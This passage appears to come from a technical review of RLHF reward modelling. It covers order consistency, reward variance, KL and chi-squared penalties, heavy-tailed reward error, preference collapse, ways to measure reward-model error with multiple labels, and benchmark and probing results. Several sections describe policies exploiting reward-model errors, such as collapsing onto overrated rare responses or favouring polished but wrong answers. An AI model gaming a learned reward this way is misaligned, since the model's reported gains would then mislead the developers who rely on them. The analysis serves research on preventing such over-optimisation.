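Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick good responses only has to put them in the right order and doesn't need to predict preference probabilities, because any strictly increasing function of the true reward picks the same responses. They call this requirement order consistency.

This allows simpler training methods. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, the winning response and the losing one, and train an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers. They use the log odds it assigns to a response as the reward. These rewards can be in the right order but have the wrong gaps between them. For three responses with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, compared equally often, a perfect classifier gives 1.42, 0 and −1.42, so both gaps are 42% too large.

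"Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling" compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry reward models in more than 12,000 runs. Gold reward models labelled between 5,000 and 40,000 pairs of responses from six language models, with error rates from 5% to 38%. The reward models being compared were small networks or decision trees that took embeddings as input, and each one picked the response it scored highest out of 500 for each new prompt. The classifiers generally picked responses with higher gold rewards, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier, although the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

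Best-of-$n$ sampling uses only the order of the scores, so this experiment could not detect any harm from wrong gaps between scores. Best-of-$n$ also limits the harm from overrated responses, because it can make a response at most $n$ times as likely. The overrated response in the earlier example would appear among 500 samples only 0.05% of the time, so best-of-500 would choose it at most that often.

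A policy trained with a KL penalty does depend on the gaps. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and equal reference probabilities, and $\beta = 1$. All four sets of learned rewards below have the right order:

| Learned rewards | Policy's probabilities | Average true reward | True reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 1.58 | 1.31 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 36.7%, 33.2%, 30.1% | 1.07 | 1.06 |
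| 20, 10, 0 | 100.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 49.0%, 44.4%, 6.6% | 1.42 | 1.22 |

The reference policy scores 1.00 on both measures. With rewards of 20, 10 and 0, the policy gets the highest true reward but does worse than the reference policy once we subtract the penalty. A developer could fix the second and third rows by changing $\beta$, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, but no value of $\beta$ fixes the last row. The same problem arises across prompts if the reward model exaggerates the gaps between rewards on some prompts and shrinks them on others, because a single $\beta$ applies to all prompts.

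Still, if the learned rewards rank every response to a prompt correctly, the optimal policy shifts probability towards better responses, so its average true reward on that prompt can't fall below the reference policy's. This guarantee can fail if even a few pairs are ranked wrongly. In the rare-response example, the reward model scores equally good responses differently in only two pairs per million, and a policy can still collapse onto the overrated response.

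### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

The size of the gaps between scores also affects how fast a policy learns. Policy training makes responses that score above average more likely and the rest less likely, so the policy changes slowly if all the likely responses have nearly the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this spread with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over responses from the current policy.

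"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the initial reward variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. The bound applies to increases in both the learned reward and the true reward. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. The paper proves that it also makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

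A reward model that ranks every response correctly can still have almost no variance in its scores across the responses the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that training a policy with such a model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong but scores a single good response far above the rest. The proof covers only policies with a separate parameter for each response.

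In their main experiment, a public reward model called ArmoRM supplied the gold reward. They trained five reward models on its labels, using different shares of pairs written by the initial policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They also compressed the gaps in the gold reward without changing its order, which gave a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance. All the rewards had the same scale, and four of the seven show the range:

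| Reward used to train the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

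Training on the compressed reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. Even training on the uncompressed gold reward raised it less than training on a learned reward model did for the first couple of passes through the prompts. Since the gold reward is the true reward in this experiment, recovering it exactly would not have given the fastest start. With longer training, however, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed, much as gold rewards rose and then fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

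After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so the negative correlation is not a reason to prefer inaccurate rewards. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest increase in gold reward. The best reward model also depended on the policy.

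Multiplying all scores by a constant raises the variance but also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimates. Razin and colleagues report that this rescaling did not change the trends in preliminary tests. For best-of-$n$ sampling, by contrast, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, which supports the argument for order consistency in that setting.

### A penalty that limits rare responses

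Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain why the KL penalty gives so little protection against rare overrated responses. Let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error in score gaps on pairs from the reference policy, and define the coverage coefficient

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error in the reward gap between a response from $\pi$ and one from the reference policy is at most $\bar\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. In the rare-response example, $\bar\varepsilon$ is 0.014, but the coverage coefficient of the collapsed policy is about a million, so the bound is 14. The actual average error is about 10. The policy KL is just 13.8 nats because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, not the ratio.

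Their remedy is to add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the coverage coefficient. With the KL penalty alone, the optimal ratio $z = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ satisfies $\beta \ln z = r(y) - c$ for some constant $c$. With both penalties it satisfies

$$\beta\,(z + \ln z) = r(y) - c.$$

For large rewards, the ratio now grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the largest possible ratio is about $1 + R/\beta$, up to a constant factor, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ for the KL penalty alone. In the rare-response example, the equation gives a ratio of 18, so the policy chooses the overrated response 0.0018% of the time instead of 99.8%. The drawback is that the policy would choose a rare response just as seldom if it really were 10 points better.

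The DPO version of this method, χPO, replaces the log-ratio in the loss with the ratio plus its logarithm, and clips extreme values. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$ and $n$ comparisons, its shortfall in true reward relative to any policy $\pi^*$ is at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $V$ limits the implicit reward gaps. Only the coverage of $\pi^*$ matters, so the trained policy competes with every policy that the data cover well, even if the class contains others that they cover badly. The constants are less encouraging, since $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 for $R = 5$. The theorem also assumes that the class contains the optimal policy under the new penalty, which means it covers errors from limited data but not from a misspecified reward.

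An example from the paper shows how DPO and the chi-squared version differ. A safe response has a reference probability of one half and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have probabilities of $1/(2n)$ each, where $n$ is the number of comparisons in the data. The developer knows that one of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but not which. A fourth response has a reward of 0. With $n = 1{,}000$, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the fitted reward may then favour the wrong one. If it does, DPO with $\beta = 0.05$ would choose that response 96% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.02. The chi-squared version would choose the safe response more than 99% of the time, for an average of 0.50. A larger $\beta$ helps DPO but also keeps it closer to the reference policy, so its best average is about 0.47.

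Huang and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline:

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With standard settings (first row), the difference is within the margin of error. But χPO tolerates a weak penalty and long training much better, which matters most to a developer who can't test many settings.

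### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies reach an arbitrarily high learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, those policies gain almost nothing in true reward, so almost all of their gain in learned reward is error.

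Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$. An error above a million then has a probability of $10^{-12}$. A policy that raises that probability to $10^{-5}$ increases the average learned reward by at least 10, at a policy KL of about 0.00015 nats. If the learned reward were normally distributed, the same KL could raise its average by at most 0.017 standard deviations. With heavy tails, the constant $Z$ in the policy formula is infinite for every $\beta$, so no optimal policy exists, however strong the penalty.

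Light-tailed error can be harmless to the true reward if it is independent of it. The policy formula multiplies the reference policy by $e^{V/\beta}$ for the true reward and by $e^{X/\beta}$ for the error. If the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ is finite, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of true rewards, so the policy gets the same average true reward as it would with an exact reward model. The error only increases the policy KL. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has no upper limit, its average under the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

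In practice, a reward model's errors are probably not independent of the true quality of the answers it scores. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes larger errors on padded answers than on concise ones, and the padded answers may also be worse.

In a test for heavy tails, Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, scored 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and the scores were roughly normal. The best token sequence found in a direct search for high scores was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise policy KL by 13.35 nats and average reward by only about 0.02. These results are evidence against heavy tails in this reward model, but they do not rule out errors like the one in the rare-response example, which involves no heavy tail. A sample of 16,000 responses has less than a 2% chance of containing a particular one-in-a-million response.

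Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. A tight enough bound also limits the probability of rare, overrated responses. Capping the overrated response's advantage at 5 instead of 10 would reduce its probability at $\beta = 0.5$ from 99.8% to 2.2%.

### Bias that remains when the reward is exact

Even a preference KL of zero does not ensure that the policy's responses reflect what people prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) aims for a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time, such a policy produces A in 60% of the cases where it produces either one. The KL-penalised policy's probabilities are instead proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, which matches this target only if $\beta = 1$ and the reference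 policy is uniform.

Suppose A and B are the only responses, 60% of people prefer A, and the reference policy chooses A 90% of the time. The odds for A are 1.5 to 1 among people and 9 to 1 in the reference policy. At $\beta = 1$, the trained policy's odds are the product of these, 13.5 to 1, so it chooses A 93% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the 1.5 is raised to the tenth power before multiplying, and the trained policy chooses A 99.8% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the minority's choice almost disappears, preference collapse. They show that replacing the KL penalty with another divergence from the same broad family does not remove the bias. This family includes the chi-squared divergence, so using it to limit the damage from reward error does not remove the bias either.

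Their solution replaces the penalty with a bonus of $-\ln\pi(y)$ for each response. On average this bonus equals the policy's entropy, and the optimal policy is then exactly proportional to $e^r$. Rewarding variety could also reward gibberish, so they restrict the bonus to responses that resemble natural language. For Llama-2-7B, the KL divergence between the trained policy and the preferences implied by the reward model fell from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 with the restricted bonus. For the smaller OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68.

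Matching people's preferences in this way suits questions of taste better than questions of fact. If 60% of annotators recognise the correct answer to a sum, a policy that matches them gives the wrong answer 40% of the time. The target also depends on how many ways an answer can be phrased. If answers A and B have equal rewards, but A has two equally good wordings and B has only one, a policy proportional to $e^r$ chooses A two-thirds of the time.

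## What tests on human preference data reveal about the remaining error

When the labels come from people instead of a gold reward model, developers test a reward model on choices held back from training. They report its loss, or its accuracy, which is the share of comparisons where it scores the annotator's choice higher. If each pair has a single label, developers can't determine the preference KL from either figure, because a wrong prediction may be the reward model's mistake, or the annotator may hold a minority view.

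### Two populations that single labels cannot distinguish

Suppose that for each test pair, a reward model predicts a 70% chance that an annotator will prefer response A to response B. In one population, 70% of the annotators judging each pair prefer A. In another, all annotators prefer A on 70% of the pairs and B on the rest.

| | Annotators split 70–30 on every pair | Annotators unanimous on every pair |
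|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Expected loss (nats) | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Label entropy (nats) | 0.611 | 0 |
| Preference KL (nats) | 0 | 0.611 |
| Chance that two annotators agree on a pair | 58% | 100% |

The reward model has the same loss and accuracy on both populations, even though it is perfect for the first and badly wrong for the second. A second label on each pair can distinguish the populations, because two annotators agree $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of the time in the first and always agree in the second.

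Two labels per pair are also enough to estimate the average squared error in the predicted probabilities. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be 1 if the first and second annotators pick A and 0 otherwise. If they choose independently, each with probability $p$ of picking A, and the model predicts $q$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1-q)(y_2-q)\big]=(p-q)^2.$$

A single pair gives a very noisy estimate, but averaging over thousands of pairs removes most of the noise. In the table, the result is 0 for the first population and 0.21 for the second. By Pinsker's inequality, the preference KL is at least twice this figure, so it is at least 0.42 nats for the second population.

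Estimating the preference KL itself takes more labels per pair. We have to subtract the label entropy from the loss, and small samples make annotators look more unanimous than they are. If 80% of people prefer A, the entropy is 0.50 nats, but the entropy calculated from four votes averages 0.35, which makes the estimated preference KL 0.15 nats too high on average. With 25 votes, the bias is about 0.02 nats.

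### What single labels can establish

Single labels still bound the preference KL. It can't exceed the model's expected loss, because entropy is never negative. It is also at least the gap between the model's expected loss and that of any better model. If one reward model has an expected loss of 0.61 nats and another has 0.58 on the same comparisons, the first has a preference KL of at least 0.03 nats.

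Calibration gives another lower limit. A reward model is calibrated if annotators agree with it 80% of the time on the pairs where it predicts 80%, and likewise for every other prediction. Checking this takes only one label per pair, because we can group pairs with similar predictions. If annotators pick the favoured response 75% of the time when the model predicts 90%, the preference KL for that group is at least

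$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.9}+0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.1}=0.092\text{ nats}.$$

But good calibration does not guarantee a low preference KL. The model that always predicts 70% is perfectly calibrated for both populations in the table.

### Datasets with several labels per item

Few preference datasets have enough labels per pair for this purpose. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses three that have several, and gives the average share of annotators who chose the majority option:

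| Dataset | Annotators per pair | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit summaries | 7.6 | 84% |

These shares are hard to convert into choice probabilities. Four people choosing by coin flip would produce an average majority share of 69%, so MultiPref's lower figure of 63% probably reflects ties or the selection of pairs. The paper also shows that a small ensemble of reward models can match vote shares better than any single model that picks every winner with certainty. A Bradley–Terry reward model is not limited in this way, because it can predict a 63% preference.

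In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that annotators preferred opposite responses in 45.6% of MultiPref pairs. In HelpSteer2, 43.5% of responses received helpfulness ratings at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4. They conclude that opinions often form separate clusters, which a single score can't represent. But as with the earlier MultiPref figures, chance alone could explain the MultiPref result. If four annotators each independently picked the better response 86% of the time, they would disagree on 45% of pairs. Disagreement also depends on what annotators are asked. They agreed completely about harmlessness in 87.1% of MultiPref examples.

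Wang, He and colleagues compared the distribution of scores that their own reward model produces for each response with the HelpSteer2 ratings. For helpfulness, the model's distributions were closer to the human ones on all three distance measures than a baseline that predicts the same distribution for every response. For correctness, the model beat this baseline on one measure and lost narrowly on the other two. Its uncertainty was still informative. On the helpfulness pairs of the RMB benchmark, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% when the researchers discarded the 30% of pairs on which the model was least certain. This shows that the model can tell easy pairs from hard ones, but its probabilities could still be wrong.

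*Artificial Hivemind* has the most labels per pair, with 25 annotators for each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended questions. That is enough for a useful estimate of preference KL, but the paper compares model scores with average ratings by correlation. It finds lower correlations where people disagree or rate the responses as similar in quality. A correlation ignores the scale of the scores, so it can't show whether the predicted probabilities are right.

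Correlations also tend to fall in any group of responses with similar ratings, even if the model's errors are no larger there. For example, if a model's score equals the average human rating plus an independent error with the same variance as the ratings, the score and the rating have a correlation of 0.71. Among responses whose ratings have half the standard deviation, the correlation drops to 0.45. Part of the reported decline may therefore come from how the researchers selected the responses.

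*Judging with Confidence* (2025) avoids the shortage of human labels by collecting ten judgements from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on each of 1,000 test prompts. Calibration to those judgements is weak evidence of calibration to people. The paper also compares training on ten labels for each of 5,000 prompts with training on one label for each of 50,000. Single labels are adequate for training because the expected loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probability, but they can't show how close the trained model came to that probability.

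A reward model can also be calibrated on average across a group of annotators while being miscalibrated for individual annotators. *PEBS* (2026) therefore fits a separate scale and offset for each annotator and pulls these estimates towards the group average. It cites a benchmark on which the best reward models predicted individual users' preferences with 75.9% accuracy.

### How accurate a perfect reward model would be

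Even a reward model with zero preference KL can't predict every human choice. Its accuracy would be the average probability of the majority's choice. If two independent annotators agree on a share $a$ of pairs, this maximum lies between

$$a \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

Wang, He and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63% for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which puts the maximum accuracy of a reward model somewhere between 63% and 75%. The maximum is 75% if every pair is equally contentious, and 63% if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. A reward model with 63% accuracy on such data might be as accurate as possible or up to 12 points short.

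### What benchmark labels represent

Many benchmarks avoid this problem by using questions with an answer that their designers consider correct. *RewardBench 2* presents 1,865 prompts, mostly with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Its labels come from different sources in each of six domains:

- **Factuality:** two language models judge each response independently, and the label counts only if they agree.
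- **Precise instruction following:** a program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u".
- **Mathematics:** a majority vote proposes the correct answer, and the researchers check every example.
- **Safety:** GPT-4o applies written rubrics about when to refuse.
- **Focus:** modified prompts produce off-topic responses, which count as wrong without an individual check.
- **Ties:** the researchers write questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

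None of these labels records which response people would choose. The last domain does test the size of score gaps, which accuracy usually misses. To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above the incorrect ones and keep the score gaps among correct answers smaller than the gap between correct and incorrect ones.

Wang, He and colleagues compare reward models on several benchmarks. The scores of three models show how much the type of label matters:

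| Benchmark | What determines the label | Starling-RM-34B | ArmoRM 8B | Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | The mixture described above | 45.5% | 66.5% | 78.2% |
| RM-Bench | Errors deliberately added to a response | 67.1% | 67.7% | 82.6% |
| JudgeBench | Objective correctness | 63.8% | 53.2% | 73.4% |
| PPE Correctness | Objective correctness | 60.3% | 61.4% | 75.1% |
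| PPE Preference | Human choices | 62.8% | 60.6% | 70.6% |

ArmoRM leads Starling by 21 points on RewardBench 2 but trails it by 2 points on human preferences. The Skywork model leads on every test, and its lowest score is on human preferences. Disagreement between people lowers the highest possible score on that test, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model makes its largest errors there.

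The best model in the *RewardBench 2* paper, from mid-2025, scored 77.2%. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0% for an agent-based judge built on a 27-billion-parameter model, and 84.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar reward model. A version of the Skywork model trained on 40 million pairs reaches 86.5%. Size alone does not determine the score, since the agent-based method scored only 82.9% with a 122-billion-parameter model. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a general language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also did well as a judge, averaging 77.2% over five domains.

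Precise instruction following remains difficult. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (October 2026) reports that a judge that can use tools scored 55.0% on this domain, while the next best model it tested scored 41.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had already scored 55.3% in 2025. As with written reasoning, extra computation may explain part of the judge's lead over the next best model, but the two also differ in training.

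A high benchmark score also does not guarantee a good policy. *RewardBench 2* found that the policy can be much worse if it and the reward model come from different model families.

### The same linear model trained on four datasets

Pukdee and colleagues kept the model class fixed and changed the training data. They froze Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, used its internal states as features, and trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested all four on the same UltraFeedback comparisons. The averages below are over five runs, and the last column is a version of the connectivity measure from their error bound:

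| Training data | Accuracy | Average gap in learned reward | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 74.0% | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.8% | 10.5 | 0.9 |
| SHP | 78.4% | 8.8 | 15.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 82.2% | 11.3 | 9.0 |

The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, so the experiment measures agreement with Skywork, not with people. Annotator noise in the test labels can't explain the errors, because the Skywork model gives each response a fixed score.

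Every linear model used the same features, so the class contains a reward function with at least 82.2% accuracy on this test. The model trained on HH-RLHF falls 8 points short of that because of its training data, not limited capacity. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of which responses were chosen from the effect of how people or models labelled them. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the differences to connectivity and reward gaps together. The two safety-focused datasets have low connectivity to UltraFeedback's general questions, while SHP has the highest connectivity but the smallest gaps. But with only four datasets, many combinations of two factors would fit about as well.

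The other 17.8% of errors have no clear cause. A linear function of the features may not be able to reproduce Skywork's judgements, 10,000 pairs may be too few, or the UltraFeedback training labels may conflict with the Skywork test labels. Training on labels from the Skywork model would remove any such conflict. If accuracy then levelled off below 100% as the data grew, the restriction to linear functions would probably be the cause of the remaining errors.

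### Probes of what reward models represent

A reward model may give an inaccurate score even though its internal state contains the relevant information. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for that information with linear probes in *Probing Preference Representations*. They froze each reward model and trained a linear classifier to predict a label from the internal state at the last token. The labels covered harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

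Reward training seems to make some qualities easier for a probe to detect. With two labels per quality, a probe of the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B chat model identified harmless responses with 80.4% accuracy, compared with 86.5% and 90.9% for probes of two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. For correctness, accuracy was 69.4% for the chat model and 70.3% and 72.6% for the same two reward models. The networks are similar in size, so the improvement on harmlessness came from training rather than extra capacity.

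Five reward models with 2 to 8 billion parameters all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, likely because the probes gave every response the most common label. If so, the score gives no information about what the models represent.

A low score doesn't prove that information is missing either. Huo and colleagues trained each classifier for only one pass, and a nonlinear probe might find what a linear one misses. A high score doesn't prove that the reward model uses the information, because the layer that computes the reward may ignore it. If a correct answer gets a low reward but a probe can detect that it is correct, that would suggest a problem in the final layer or its training. If the probe fails, the cause would remain unclear.

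### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 models and 256,000 for Gemma models. Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. One ranked several forms of "love" and "wonder" near the top and violent words and slurs at the bottom. The other gave high scores to "freedom" and most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code.

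Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using data from a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million comparisons of 7,530 items. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a reward model and the human ranking therefore put a random pair of items in the same order about 64% of the time, while two reward models did so about 78% of the time.

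Some of the largest disagreements between humans and the reward models were over references to identity groups. Humans ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training is responsible, because such terms may appear more often in rejected responses. If so, the fault is in the data, but the developers document their training data too poorly for anyone to trace the low scores to particular comparisons.

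They also found that more frequent words tended to get higher scores. After they controlled for whether a word was positive or negative, the effect remained significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest" prompt and in eight for a prompt about the "worst" thing ever. This suggests that the effect comes from pretraining, since next-word prediction depends on word frequency and there is no obvious reason a reward should. Reward models with the same base model also ranked tokens slightly more similarly than their leaderboard positions would predict.

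Neither finding measures preference KL. One-word answers are rare in most preference data, so errors on them add little to preference KL. The website's users also saw pictures, answered a different question ("Which do you rank higher?") and were not a representative sample. The ten models differ in data, size and training, so their disagreements can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

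### Changing the wording or style

A change of wording that preserves what people care about should leave the reward almost unchanged. Christian and colleagues found that replacing "greatest" with "best" in the prompt made little difference to the ranking of tokens. Small changes to an answer could matter much more. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" at 4.6. An automated search for high-scoring short answers to the same prompt found the same word between double asterisks, which scored 9.0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap implies that 99% of people would prefer the version with asterisks.

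The search looks for extreme scores, so this example doesn't show how large such effects usually are. It also doesn't show what causes them. Asterisks often mark bold text, which annotators may have liked in longer answers, and the reward model may have extended that preference to a case where it makes no sense.

RM-Bench tests style more systematically. As *RightDiff* (2026) explains, its pairs combine deliberately added errors with changes of style. Each prompt has three versions of the correct answer and three of the incorrect one, which gives nine pairs. The correct answer has the more polished style in the easy pairs, and the incorrect answer has it in the hard ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists these accuracies:

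| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on a Skywork dataset | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B, v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B, v0.2 | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, trained on 40 million pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The first two models do worse than chance on the hard pairs, so they score the polished wrong answer above the plain correct one more often than not. Increasing the size from 9 to 27 billion parameters made no difference. The last three rows use the same 8-billion-parameter base model, and its accuracy on hard pairs rose from 49.3% to 93.5% with newer data and training. The earlier failure therefore wasn't caused by a limit on what the network could represent. Since the data and the training procedure may both have changed, the scores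 don't show how much each contributed.

A low score on the hard pairs may not mean that a reward model has failed to learn human preferences. If annotators often choose a polished answer without noticing its mistake, a reward model that reproduces their choices perfectly will also prefer that answer. Collecting many independent human votes on each RM-Bench pair would show how often annotators make this choice.
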